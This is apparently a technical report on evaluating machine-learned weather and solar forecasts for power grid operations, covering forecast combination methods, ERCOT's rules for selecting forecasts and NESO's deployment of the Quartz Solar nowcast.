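*A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) compared two machine-learned models, GraphCast and FCN3, with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, HRES, at 12 stations in difficult terrain. HRES had the lowest RMSE overall. FCN3 did best in high winds, though all three substantially underestimated their speed.

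Forecasts improve when developers tune a model on measurements from the sites they need to forecast. In *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025) tuned GFT-HQ on Hydro-Québec's data for 2016–2023 and tested its wind forecasts against 65 masts near wind farms from January 2024 to January 2025. For 6 to 72 hours ahead, its mean absolute error in wind speed was 15% lower than that of the IFS. The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from the learned model, because correcting the IFS with the same mast data would also have reduced its error.

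GFT-HQ also predicts ice on turbine blades, which can cut a wind farm's output by tens of megawatts within minutes. Its average precision for icing in the next 24 hours was 0.73, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for a forecast based only on how often icing occurred in the past.

*Supporting renewable energy planning and operation with data-driven high-resolution ensemble weather forecast* (2025) describes a more detailed model and includes turbine output in its test. The model produces 100 ten-day forecasts at 1 km and 15-minute resolution in under an hour on one graphics processor. Its developers reported better accuracy and economic results than existing methods, but they designed it for a single wind farm.

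For solar, *SolarSeer* (Bai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses six hours of satellite images instead of a weather analysis. It predicts cloud, then sunlight, across the contiguous United States for the next 24 hours, and takes under three seconds to run. The paper compared it with HRRR, NOAA's hourly physics-based model with a 3 km grid, using data for 2023. SolarSeer's RMSE for sunlight was 27.28% lower when ERA5 served as the truth, but only 15.35% lower at 1,800 weather stations.

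The difference arises mainly because Bai and colleagues trained SolarSeer to reproduce ERA5's sunlight values. SolarSeer therefore scores better on the ERA5 test by matching ERA5's errors as well as the real weather, an advantage HRRR lacks. ERA5 also averages sunlight over cells about 28 km across, so the test favours a smooth forecast. At a weather station, individual clouds add errors that neither model can avoid, which makes the percentage gap smaller. Errors in PV Live have the same effect when operators compare solar forecasts. The station figure also covers only forecasts issued at 06:00 UTC.

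Changes from one hour to the next matter more to a control room that has to cover ramps in solar output. SolarSeer's RMSE on these changes was 50.12% lower than HRRR's when measured against ERA5, but only 16.90% lower at the stations. The station results are the better guide for an operator, although HRRR was a weak baseline there. Its errors were only slightly smaller than those of a calculation that assumed clear skies, and a commercial supplier would normally correct HRRR before using it. Bai and colleagues also measured sunlight, not solar power, so their percentages don't translate directly into megawatts.

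### Record-breaking weather

Record heat and cold can produce the highest demand of the year, so a weather model that fails on such days is a risk to the grid even if its average error is low. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier in ERA5 than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records.

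HRES predicted record-breaking weather more accurately than the learned models at almost every lead time, even though most of the learned models had lower errors across all weather. The learned models' errors also grew as records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data.

Critics replied that the test was unfair to models that predict an average. If a day's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38 or 40°C, the best forecast of the average is 38°C. If the old record is 39°C and researchers look only at the days that broke it, even this best forecast is always 2°C too low. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and also tested cases in which the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still performed better.

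That extra test didn't settle whether it is fair to compare a smoothed forecast with a single physics-based run. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that HRES predicts records much more often, while learned models generally score better when false alarms matter more than misses. All the models contained similar amounts of information once the analysis separated out their systematic errors. Operators who worry more about a shortage than about the cost of spare capacity would give more weight to misses, which favours HRES if they use the forecasts uncorrected.

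*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022 from WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, a version of GenCast, with those from the IFS ensemble. For record heat three days ahead, the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a probability forecast, was 24% lower for WeatherNext 2 and 21% lower for WeatherGen than for the IFS ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

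Many energy forecasters already correct their weather data, so they gain less from switching to a machine-learned model. With EMOS correction, the IFS ensemble's Brier score improved by 14%, and only 9–16% of records were above its range. However, EMOS predicted too many records. WeatherNext 2 was about 12% better than the corrected ensemble, and WeatherGen was about 8% better.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compares four learned ensembles with the IFS ensemble on record heat, cold and wind, using a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that counts only the part of the forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four scored 18–34% better than the IFS on heat records and 34–41% better on cold records. On wind records, three scored 16–19% better, but a small version of GenCast scored 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of those three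 were slightly worse than the IFS on the most extreme wind records.

Even for heat, the improvement did not always mean better forecasts of the records that happened. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage at the record threshold came from cases where no record occurred, mainly because it gave fewer false alarms. The results also depended on the reference data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used ERA5, but when they repeated the comparison with ECMWF's operational analyses, three of the learned ensembles did worse than the IFS on ordinary temperatures. WeatherNext 2, whose developers had tuned it on those analyses, remained ahead.

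These results weaken the claim that learned models can't predict unprecedented weather, at least for temperature. They are less reassuring about wind, and the grid cells in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test were too large to show local peaks or gusts. Physics World reported that Zhang's team is now also testing learned ensembles.

### Utilities that use learned weather models

Santee Cooper, the largest power provider in South Carolina, is one of the few utilities to name the machine-learned weather model it uses for its demand forecasts. Google Cloud (2026) announced on 3 September that the utility, which had previously relied on traditional weather models, was using WeatherNext 2. Utility Dive reported that Google was helping Santee Cooper build a custom version. The custom version is meant to account for two artificial lakes large enough to affect the local weather.

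A one-degree error in the temperature forecast shifts the utility's demand forecast by about 100 MW. On the coldest winter day, this can cost up to $100,000 an hour on the spot market, or $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the utility's chief financial officer told Power Magazine. Google Cloud put the target for savings at up to $3 million a year, equal to 30 such hours. These figures are the expectations of the utility and its supplier rather than measured results. It is also unclear from the announcement whether schedulers only consult the forecasts or whether the forecasts feed directly into scheduling software.

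Hydro-Québec and Silurian AI tested the weather model GFT-HQ on past data, including November 2024, when ice brought down a transmission line from the Romaine hydroelectric complex. The model's forecasts for that month showed a high risk of ice in the area one to three days ahead, but the researchers produced them afterwards. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, advises system operators to prepare for learned weather models and to validate them before use. EPRI's *Load Forecasting Initiative* still lists the limited range of variables these models cover as one of their weaknesses.

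## Combining several forecasts and choosing when they disagree

An operator often has more than one forecast of the same quantity, because it buys forecasts from two suppliers or runs one demand model on several weather forecasts. Most scheduling software accepts only one value for each hour, so the operator has to average the forecasts or pick one. Some operators automate the choice. In Australia, for example, generators rank their self-forecasts by priority, and AEMO's system uses the highest-ranked valid one.

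### What a second forecast adds

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using the past errors of each to set its weight. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either forecast alone. The gain depends on how accurate the two forecasts are and how strongly their errors are correlated.

For two unbiased forecasts, the best weight on the first is:

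w1 = (s2² − r·s1·s2) ÷ (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2)

Here s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two forecasts' errors, and r is the correlation between those errors, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step. The second forecast gets the remaining weight, w2 = 1 − w1, and the blend's error variance is w1²·s1² + w2²·s2² + 2·w1·w2·r·s1·s2.

Suppose supplier A's wind forecast has an error of 100 MW and supplier B's has an error of 150 MW.

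| Correlation (r) | Best weight on A | Error of the best blend | Error of a simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 83 MW | 90 MW |
| 0.3 | 77% | 93 MW | 102 MW |
| 0.6 | 93% | 99.7 MW | 112 MW |
| 0.8 | 124% | 98 MW | 119 MW |

If the two suppliers' errors are uncorrelated, adding the forecast from B, the weaker supplier, still cuts the error by 17%. At a correlation of 0.6, it adds almost nothing, and a simple average is worse than using A alone. When the correlation is above two-thirds, the formula gives B a negative weight, because the gap between the two forecasts helps predict A's error. Operators should be wary of negative weights, since a small mistake in estimating the correlation can change their sign.

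A supplier's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a second source. If supplier A had an error of 100 MW and supplier B 110 MW, with a correlation of 0.9 between their errors, the best blend would still have an error of about 100 MW. A less accurate supplier whose errors were unrelated to A's could be much more useful.

The formula also assumes that someone has already removed any bias. If two solar forecasts are both 5% too low, every weighted average of them is 5% too low as well.

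### Why suppliers make the same mistakes

Two suppliers may use different machine-learning methods and still share errors, because both start from the same ECMWF analysis, train on the same PV Live estimates or miss the same unreported outage.

Suppose each supplier's error has a shared part of 80 MW and an independent part of 60 MW. Each supplier's total error is then √(80² + 60²) = 100 MW, and the correlation between any two suppliers' errors is 80² ÷ 100² = 0.64. Averaging two forecasts reduces only the independent part, which leaves an error of about 91 MW. Averaging ten would reduce the error to 82 MW, and adding more could not bring it below 80 MW.

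The gap between the two forecasts depends only on the independent parts of their errors, because the shared part cancels. If the errors follow a normal distribution and their typical size doesn't change, the average has an error of about 91 MW whether the suppliers agree exactly or differ by 150 MW. But difficult weather tends to increase both the gap and the error, so a wide gap is a useful warning, while a narrow gap is weaker evidence that the forecast is safe.

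ERCOT had other reasons for using several wind forecasters. Its representative said in Reuters Events' *Texas wind set for real-time forecast boost in move to faster dispatch* that one supplier may be better at short range and another at longer range, and that several together provide "good checks and balances". A second supplier helps catch a broken feed or a fault in one company's model, but it helps much less when both forecasts put a storm in the wrong place.

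An operator can calculate the correlation between suppliers' forecast errors from its own archive, using forecasts issued at the same time for the same hour. It should do this separately for storms, fog and other difficult conditions, because errors with a low average correlation may still coincide on days when the grid is short of generating capacity.

### Ways to set the weights

The simplest method gives every forecast the same weight. A common alternative weights each forecast by the inverse of its recent mean squared error. For suppliers A and B, this gives A a weight of 69%, which is the best weight only if their errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.6, the blend has an error of 104 MW, which is worse than A alone. The operator also has to choose how much past data to use when setting the weights. With a short window, the weights adjust quickly when a supplier improves, but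 a supplier can also gain weight after a fortnight of good luck.

Weights can also vary with the weather. One supplier may do better in fog and another when showers are passing, so the operator sorts past days by weather type and fits weights for each. But rare types provide few examples. If a region has 20 foggy mornings a year, two years of records give only 40 cases. Moving the fitted weights partway back towards equality limits the error from a small sample.

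Stacking trains another model to combine the suppliers' forecasts. The model takes those forecasts as inputs, along with the hour, wind direction and similar data, and learns how much weight to give each one under different conditions. Training requires an archive of forecasts as the suppliers originally issued them, because reruns with a newer model would make a supplier look better than it was at the time. The operator has to refit the combining model when a supplier changes its own, and needs a fallback for missing inputs.

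*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that simple averages of forecasts often do better than complex weighting schemes that ought to win given enough data. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis, cited in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), attributed it to uncertainty in estimating the weights. If the best weights are nearly equal, estimated weights can easily be further from them than equal weights are.

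If two suppliers' forecasts have errors of 100 and 110 MW with a correlation of 0.6, the best blend puts 62% of the weight on the first and has an error of 93.3 MW. Equal weights give 93.9 MW, so knowing the best weights perfectly would reduce the error by less than 1 MW. An operator that estimated the weights from 30 independent days would have an error of about 95 MW on average, and would need roughly 70 such days to match equal weights.

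*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from statistical tests of accuracy. It found that the weights of two combinations of the same models must differ surprisingly widely before their accuracy differs meaningfully. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still describes the performance of estimated optimal weights as poor. In its opening example, correcting the averaged forecast improved accuracy more than averaging had. This suggests that an operator should look for patterns in the combined forecast's errors before refining its weights.

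Much of this evidence comes from economics, where data are often scarce. A grid operator records 8,760 hourly errors a year, although these amount to far fewer independent observations because neighbouring hours share the same weather. Equal weights are a sensible starting point when the suppliers are similar in quality, but if one is clearly worse, they work badly, as the simple average of A and B showed, and the operator should first drop that supplier or reduce its weight.

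### When an average hides a steep ramp

Averaging suppliers' forecasts can smooth out a ramp, just as training on squared error does. Suppose two suppliers agree that wind output will fall from 5,000 MW to 1,000 MW over two hours once a weather front has passed. Supplier A expects the fall to start at 1pm, and supplier B at 3pm. The average of their forecasts shows the same fall spread over four hours, from 1pm to 5pm.

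| Time | A (MW) | B (MW) | Average (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 14:00 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| 15:00 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 16:00 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 17:00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both suppliers forecast a fall of 2,000 MW an hour, but the average of their forecasts falls by only 1,000 MW an hour, over four hours. An engineer who planned from the average would schedule plant that could increase its output by about 17 MW a minute, when the system will need 33 MW a minute whichever supplier is right. If supplier A is right, the system would also be 2,000 MW short at 3pm.

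If the two timings are equally likely, the averaged forecast still has a 29% lower RMSE over many such days than either supplier's forecast, and the same MAE. An operator that selects a blend on RMSE alone may therefore choose one that regularly understates ramps.

One remedy is to average the timing of the fall instead of the output. The combined forecast would then show the fall starting at 2pm with its full steepness, though the start could still be an hour out. Another is to use the averaged output to estimate the afternoon's energy and keep both original forecasts on the screen for planning ramps. The engineer can then check that enough plant is ready for a steep fall at either time.

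### How ERCOT selects a forecast

ERCOT produces several demand forecasts and marks one as in use. Woodfin and Billo (2024), in *Board Education*, explained to ERCOT's board how the forecasts differ. Four of them, labelled E, E1, E2 and E3, come from the same in-house model, which uses neural networks and linear regression. They differ only in the weather forecast they use. E and E1 each apply a single weather forecast, such as the American or the European one, to the whole state. E2 uses the most extreme weather forecast for each zone for the next day, and E3 does the same for four or more days ahead. Two more demand forecasts come from ERCOT's energy management system, and ERCOT was about to add one from an outside supplier.

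A seventh forecast, M, is the simple average of the six. The in-house model produces four of the six, so it has the most influence on M, and the one deliberately extreme forecast can also shift the average. If E2 put tomorrow's peak at 76,000 MW and the other five put it at 70,000 MW, M would be 71,000 MW. When the four E forecasts agree, operators can be more confident about the weather, but the agreement doesn't help them detect a mistake in the model all four share.

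To separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the demand model, ERCOT reruns its demand models with the weather that actually occurred and compares the results with actual demand. If a forecast missed by 2,000 MW and the rerun misses by 500 MW in the same direction, most of the error came from the weather forecast. Switching to another demand model with the same weather input would have helped little.

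Staff at two desks choose the forecast. The desk that commits power stations reviews the demand forecasts and selects one for the next day. ERCOT bases the choice on history, model performance and weather conditions (Khan, 2025, *Probabilistic Near-term Uncertainty & Risk Assessments*). Recent performance can be misleading on days when supply is tight, because a forecast may look too high after large consumers voluntarily cut their demand. Woodfin and Billo note that ERCOT's posted forecasts generally do not subtract these cuts, so that the consumers can see that the system needs them.

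ERCOT's Reliability Risk Desk chooses between two suppliers for wind forecasts and two for solar. ERCOT used a single wind forecaster until 2017 and let operators select the active wind forecast in 2018 (Mago, 2021, *Wind and Solar Forecasting Practices at ERCOT*). The selected hourly forecast goes by default into generators' operating plans and the studies used to decide whether to start more plant. The selected forecast for the next two hours feeds automatically into five-minute dispatch (Mago, 2023, *Usage of Probabilistic Wind and Solar Forecasts at ERCOT*). ERCOT's meteorologists also watch for uncertain weather and recommend actions to the control room.

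ERCOT (2025) gives operators a numerical rule for switching between wind forecasts. They consider switching if the selected forecast has exceeded what the wind farms could produce by more than 2,000 MW for at least three hours, or by more than 3,000 MW for at least one hour. A reliability concern can also justify a switch, but in every case the other supplier's forecast must have been more accurate. The operator records the errors of both forecasts and informs the shift supervisor. The solar rule has no megawatt threshold and applies when an over-forecast causes a reliability concern.

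The thresholds cover only forecasts that are too high. That makes sense for reliability, because a wind shortfall can leave the system without enough power, while the operator can usually curtail surplus wind. However, a forecast could stay 2,000 MW too low for hours and cause needless plant starts without triggering the rule.

ERCOT also warns operators against "chasing the forecast", or switching repeatedly for a small gain in accuracy. If the two forecasts are 1,500 MW apart, each switch moves the plan for the whole system by 1,500 MW. The supplier that did better in the last hour may have been lucky. Requiring a large error that lasts for hours before a switch prevents many switches based on luck, because errors caused by a misplaced weather system tend to persist.

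Dispatch has a faster safeguard. ERCOT's software adds a predicted wind ramp to the amount that other generators must supply. If wind output moves in the opposite direction to the prediction for more than 25 minutes, the software reverts to a persistence forecast. The limit for solar is 35 minutes.

Traders and generators can see many of these choices. ERCOT used to publish only the demand forecast in use, though the model behind it could change from hour to hour. ERCOT's *Publish All Mid-Term Load Forecast Results* (2016) records a rule change, proposed by the trading firm Citigroup Energy, that required ERCOT to publish every forecast and mark the one in use.

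Texas Competitive Power Advocates, a power industry group, then proposed that ERCOT also be required to explain each selection and be banned from using two older demand models in operations. Its proposal, *Load Forecast Model Transparency* (ERCOT, 2019), called the models obsolete and claimed that they "chronically overstate" demand, but gave no error figures. Generators have a financial interest in such a ban because starting plants for demand that never appears tends to lower prices. ERCOT's summary of the version that went forward in 2020 kept the duty to explain but did not mention the ban. Mago described the resulting rule as applying to selections further from the average.

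Public reports of which forecast is in use can fail when they are most needed. On 6 January 2025, ERCOT changed its selection of wind and solar forecasts because of extreme weather. Three days later, in its *Notice of issue with reports containing hourly solar forecast* (2025), it told market participants that the change had removed the system-wide totals and the marker for the forecast in use from the public reports. An operator should test its reports with an unusual forecast selection before winter.

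### What to do when forecasts disagree

Suppose it is 1pm and two suppliers forecast 8,000 MW and 5,000 MW of wind for 6pm. The engineer should first check that both forecasts were issued recently and that both suppliers have live readings and the correct number of available turbines, because a fault in the data feeds can show within minutes which forecast to set aside. ERCOT's *Power Operations Bulletin # 2003* (2025) tells staff to alert the shift supervisor and the service desk if weather data are more than an hour old. If one supplier has been using readings that stopped changing at 9am, the engineer can set its forecast aside.

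If the feeds are sound, the next step is to find the physical cause of the disagreement. The suppliers may expect the same fall in wind at different times, or only one may expect ice on the turbines. A meteorologist or forecasting engineer can help identify an observation that would show which forecast is right. For example, the lower forecast might imply that wind farms in the west will start slowing down by 3pm. ERCOT's staff call its load forecasting group when demand forecasts differ widely and nobody is sure which is correct.

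The engineer then compares the costs of relying on each forecast if it turns out to be wrong. Suppose that starting enough gas plant to cover the 3,000 MW difference costs $200,000, and that a shortfall without it would cost $4 million. Starting the plant is worthwhile if the lower forecast has more than a 5% chance of being right, since 5% of $4 million is $200,000. The engineer may therefore start the plant even if the higher forecast seems much more likely. Planning for the average, 6,500 MW, would leave the system 1,500 MW short if the lower forecast was right.

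The decision may not be urgent. If a plant needs three hours to start, operators can wait until 3pm to decide, when the observations from the west will be in. Similarly, if a unit's start-up time allows ERCOT's unit-commitment staff to wait, and nothing else makes the decision urgent, they remove the software's recommendation to start it and reconsider in a later run.

ERCOT (2026) also sets out how the response should escalate as a possible shortage gets closer. When the Reliability Risk Desk sees one four to six hours ahead, it contacts wind companies whose plans look wrong and discusses whether another demand model would be more accurate. If the shortage still appears one to three hours ahead and imports can't cover it, staff check that their margins for forecast error are reasonable. If reserves also look insufficient, they discuss starting more power plants.

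The last choice is whether to change the forecast or hold more reserve. The engineer could select the 5,000 MW forecast, or keep the 8,000 MW forecast and hold an extra 3,000 MW ready. Either option prepares the system for 5,000 MW of wind. Doing both would prepare it for 2,000 MW, which neither supplier predicted. The same double counting can occur if staff select a demand forecast based on extreme weather and then add the margin they normally use with a central forecast.

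Holding extra reserve is usually better when the engineer has no good reason to prefer either forecast, because the next shift can still see the disagreement. Switching forecasts makes more sense once there is evidence that one is wrong, and entering a value manually needs even stronger justification. In each case the engineer should log both forecasts and the reason for the choice, so the operator can later check whether the rejected forecast would have done better.

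## Bringing a learned solar forecast into Britain's control room

In September 2021 National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, began working with the non-profit company Open Climate Fix on a solar nowcast for Britain's control room. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* gives the aim as holding less "spinning reserve", plant that runs below full output so that it can quickly produce more. NESO lists spending of £500,000 on the project, and three extensions added £538,500. In November 2025 Open Climate Fix announced that the forecast, called Quartz Solar, was in routine use.

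### The first test, on past data

Open Climate Fix's *Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2021) describes the first test. The researchers trained four models on data from 2020 to forecast solar output up to two hours ahead. They then tested the models at 1,000 random times between January and the start of September 2021, using PV Live's estimates as the measure of actual output. The best model, OptiFlow, had a mean absolute error of 233 MW, compared with 650 MW for the operator's existing forecast. OptiFlow uses recent satellite images to work out how the clouds are moving, projects the images forward and converts the result to solar output.

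Live data accounted for about four-fifths of OptiFlow's improvement over the operator's forecast. When OptiFlow used only weather forecasts, its average error for a single region was 9.27% of solar capacity, not much better than the operator's 9.96%. Adding recent readings from individual solar systems cut the error to 7.74%, and adding satellite images cut it to 6.34%. OptiFlow's advantage should shrink at longer range, because current cloud cover is little help in predicting tomorrow afternoon's solar output.

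The test also gave the models fresher images than a live service would have, because the newest image in each test case dated from the moment of the forecast. Open Climate Fix's *Progress Report* (2022) found that images reached the company's live system about 15 minutes late, and sometimes an hour late. A live forecast for the next half-hour might therefore start from cloud positions that were already out of date.

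### How PVNet forecasts each region

OptiFlow performed best in the test, but Open Climate Fix put a different model, PVNet, into service first because it carried less risk. PVNet developed from another of the four models, a convolutional network with a mean absolute error of 276 MW.

PVNet makes a separate forecast for each grid supply point, a place where the high-voltage transmission network feeds a local one. Britain has about 300 of them. For each one, the system uses a time sequence of satellite images and another of weather-forecast maps, both cropped to the surrounding area. In the first experiments, the cropped areas were squares roughly 100 to 130 km across.

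A three-dimensional convolutional network then processes each sequence. It slides small filters across the height and width of the images and through time, so it can detect patterns such as the edge of a cloud bank moving east. The final layers combine the results with recent solar output, the date and time, and the position of the sun to predict the region's solar output up to eight hours ahead.

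The inputs make up for one another's weaknesses. A satellite image shows that a dark cloud is coming but not exactly how much sunlight will get through it. Readings from panels already under the cloud help estimate this. Beyond a few hours, the model has to depend on the weather forecast. The service repeats the process every five minutes and sets output to zero at night.

### Why the service has a second model

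Open Climate Fix first produced its national forecast by adding up the regional ones, expecting many of the regional errors to cancel. By June 2022 its experimental Power Perceiver model had half the regional error of OptiFlow, but the national error had fallen only from 233 MW to 190 MW. The researchers found that their models forecast too high or too low in particular types of weather. Such weather often covers many regions at once, so the errors add up.

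Even a weak correlation has a large effect. Suppose 300 regional forecasts each have a typical error of 3 MW. If the errors are independent, the typical national error is √300 × 3, or about 52 MW. If each pair of errors has a correlation of just 0.1, the national error is:

√(300 × 3² × (1 + 299 × 0.1)) ≈ 289 MW

Open Climate Fix attributed the problem to errors that were not normally distributed. The correlation between the errors matters more, because normally distributed errors with the same correlation would add up in the same way.

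PV Live's national estimate doesn't equal the sum of its regional estimates, so even perfect regional forecasts wouldn't add up to the national figure. Open Climate Fix therefore added National_xg, a boosted-tree model that predicts the national total directly.

NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2026) describes which model the service uses for each part of the forecast. PVNet covers the first six hours, a blend of PVNet and National_xg covers hours six to eight, and National_xg covers the remaining hours, up to 36 for the national forecast. This split suits the inputs, since PVNet benefits most from live images.

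The blend also prevents a false ramp. Suppose PVNet predicts 6,000 MW for seven hours ahead and National_xg predicts 7,000 MW. An abrupt switch between them would add a 1,000 MW step to the forecast, which an engineer could mistake for a change in the weather. With equal weights, the blend gives 6,500 MW.

### From prototype to control-room screen

*Solar PV Nowcasting Using Deep Learning* (2022) describes two ways for Open Climate Fix to deliver the forecast. The first was a web page that needed only a login, which Open Climate Fix planned to release in July 2022. The second was a direct data connection that would let the operator's software collect the forecast automatically. The operator first had to decide how to use the numbers and prepare its systems to receive them, and Open Climate Fix did not expect the connection to be ready that year.

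To design the page, the company interviewed an operational manager from the control room and two of the operator's modelling specialists. It held a workshop on site in April 2022 and a review in June. The first design showed engineers the national forecast and PV Live's latest estimate without their having to use a mouse, and let them click through to individual regions. It left out uncertainty to keep the page simple.

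Later versions added a range of outcomes and a "delta view", which shows how the forecast has changed since an earlier one, usually from four hours before. The delta view helps an engineer who has already made a plan, because a fall of 1,000 MW since the earlier forecast may require action even if the new forecast looks ordinary. Open Climate Fix also cut the time to load data from 20 seconds to less than one.

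PVNet's early forecasts were poor when they started in darkness, a case the researchers had not trained it on. The company planned to remove these forecasts from the first release, which would have left night-shift engineers without a fresh forecast of the morning rise in solar output until the sun was up.

NESO reports that the forecast appeared on one of the control room's large screens for more than two years and that engineers consulted it daily. It gives no example or count of decisions that engineers changed because of the forecast. The original plan included exploring ways to measure how people used the system, and one of its tests of success was a measured change in balancing costs and carbon emissions.

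Open Climate Fix warned in 2022 of a high risk that the effect could not be measured during the project. The final report estimates savings from a rule of thumb and reruns of past data, not from measured changes in cost. At a conference in 2026, a speaker from Open Climate Fix still said the exact impact was difficult to measure because grid operation involves so many decisions, according to LF Energy's *Creating an Open Source Global Solar Forecast and Dashboard* (2026). NESO could have learned more by recording what the screen showed whenever engineers started a unit or changed the reserve.

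### Where "2.8 times more accurate" comes from

The accuracy figures come from several tests of different models, and they are not interchangeable.

| Test | New forecast | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 data, up to two hours ahead | OptiFlow | Operator's 2021 forecast | MAE of 233 MW against 650 MW (64% lower) |
| 2021 data, two hours ahead, more test times | Power Perceiver | Operator's 2021 forecast | MAE of 190 MW against 650 MW (71% lower) |
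| End of the project's third stage | Quartz | Two forecasts in use, PEF and BMRS | Errors 38% and 39% lower |
| Up to eight hours ahead, reported in 2024 | Quartz with an improved PVNet | PEF and BMRS | Over 40% and about 40% more accurate |

PEF is the operator's own Platform for Energy Forecasting, and BMRS is the public reporting service for Britain's balancing market.

When Open Climate Fix announced routine use on 6 November 2025, it described Quartz Solar as 2.8 times more accurate than NESO's previous tools. That figure matches OptiFlow's result in the 2021 test (650 ÷ 233 ≈ 2.8), which used past data and short-range forecasts, so it does not describe the service NESO adopted. In the same test, the convolutional network that led to PVNet was 2.4 times as accurate as the operator's forecast. By the end of the third stage, Quartz's error was 38% lower than PEF's, making it about 1.6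 times as accurate.

Some of the confusion came from NESO's own reporting. Its 2025 progress report still called the forecast with the 650 MW error the "existing" one, while the final report correctly dates that forecast to 2021. Open Climate Fix had announced that Quartz halved large errors, but pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) simplified this to halving forecast errors in general.

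Megawatt errors from 2021 are also hard to compare with current ones. The 2021 figures imply a national solar capacity of about 13 GW, while Walsh put embedded capacity alone at 17.2 GW in 2024. If OptiFlow's error had stayed the same as a share of capacity, it would have risen from 233 MW to about 310 MW.

The figure for large errors may be the most useful to a control room. With the PEF forecast, errors of 1 GW occurred on 23% of days, or about 84 days a year. With Quartz they occurred on 5% of days, or about 18. An error of that size matches the cloud shortfall in the earlier example, which left an engineer with few options at short notice. However, NESO doesn't say what dates the comparison covers, how far ahead the forecasts were made, or whether one bad half-hour was enough for a day to count.

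The demand forecast improved much less than the solar forecast. NESO found that using Quartz cut the error of its demand forecast by 8%, which it describes as many tens of megawatts. Much of the error in a demand forecast is unrelated to the sun, so even a perfect solar forecast would leave most of it in place.

### What made the project difficult

High staff turnover in the operator's forecasting team disrupted communication, although NESO records that communication improved later in the project. The direct data connection was especially vulnerable because the operator's staff needed time to specify and test it.

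Large models proved hard to put into service, which NESO attributes to the computing power, memory and time they need. Power Perceiver took several days to train on two fast graphics processors. It also predicted every pixel of the satellite images for the next two hours, but the predicted images were blurred because nobody can know exactly where each cloud will go. Open Climate Fix had planned to put Power Perceiver into service in the second half of 2022, but the finished service uses only PVNet and National_xg.

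Weather ensembles raised a similar problem. In a late extension to the project, the researchers ran PVNet on 50 versions of the weather forecast, which improved accuracy by 5% and reduced large errors by up to 12%. But each region took about five seconds, so a national forecast would take around 25 minutes, five times as long as the service's normal cycle. Downloading one month of archived weather data took 60 to 120 hours, and delays in getting the data put the work five months behind. The live service was still not using this method when the project closed.

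The European satellite service that supplied images every five minutes had predictable outages, lasting 48 hours in every 26 days and a whole month each year, or about 15% of the time. During these outages, Open Climate Fix planned to switch to a feed with an image every 15 minutes and estimate the images in between. An operator should ask for separate accuracy figures for the outages.

Other faults were smaller. The software handled clock changes because it ran on Coordinated Universal Time, but parts of the code failed in a leap year, which must have been 2024. NESO doesn't describe the effect on forecasts. The team also found that one difference in results arose because the local machine used several processors and the cloud used only one. When PV Live redrew its regions, the developers had to take time to update their data to match.

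By the end of the project the service was available more than 99.5% of the time, which allows up to 44 hours of outages a year. It was also cheap to run. In 2022 Open Climate Fix estimated that data and computing cost about £3,750 a month, excluding staff and training new models.

### Does the forecast feed control-room software?

In its announcement, Open Climate Fix described Quartz Solar as fully integrated into NESO's operations, from day-ahead scheduling to real-time control. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* also calls it fully integrated and says it helps staff decide how much reserve to hold.

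This is hard to reconcile with NESO's draft forecasting strategy of the same month, in which NESO said that staff used third-party forecasts only for reference. But elsewhere in the draft, NESO listed the forecasts from the Open Climate Fix project as available operationally in PEF.

NESO paid for Quartz's development, so it may not count Quartz as a third-party forecast. Alternatively, PEF may make Quartz available to staff without passing it to the software that schedules and instructs plant. In October 2025 NESO marked the task "Integrate Solar Nowcasting" as complete for April to June of that year, but did not explain what the integration involved.

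NESO's own new model produced the solar figures that NESO was building into its demand forecasts, so Quartz may have been only a second opinion on the screen. There is good evidence that control-room staff consulted Quartz, but it is not clear that it was ever a default input. The final report compares Quartz only with the forecasts NESO used during the project, so it doesn't show whether Quartz is better than the new in-house model.

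### Criticism of NESO's error reporting

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Kathryn Porter argued in *NESO Forecasting Errors* (2025) that NESO publishes too little about its forecast errors, and publishes it too late. When she wrote about demand forecasts in January 2025, the half-hourly data she found ended in November 2024. The average error was 609 MW and the largest was 4,686 MW. She called for NESO to publish errors at one-minute intervals, for forecasts made four and eight hours ahead, and for each component of the forecast, including renewable and embedded generation.

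The NESO reply that Porter quotes concerns a dispute over how close Britain came to a shortage on 8 January 2025, not her complaint about forecast data. NESO insisted that it had held 1,400 MW in reserve against the loss of the largest generator, rather than the 580 MW quoted online.

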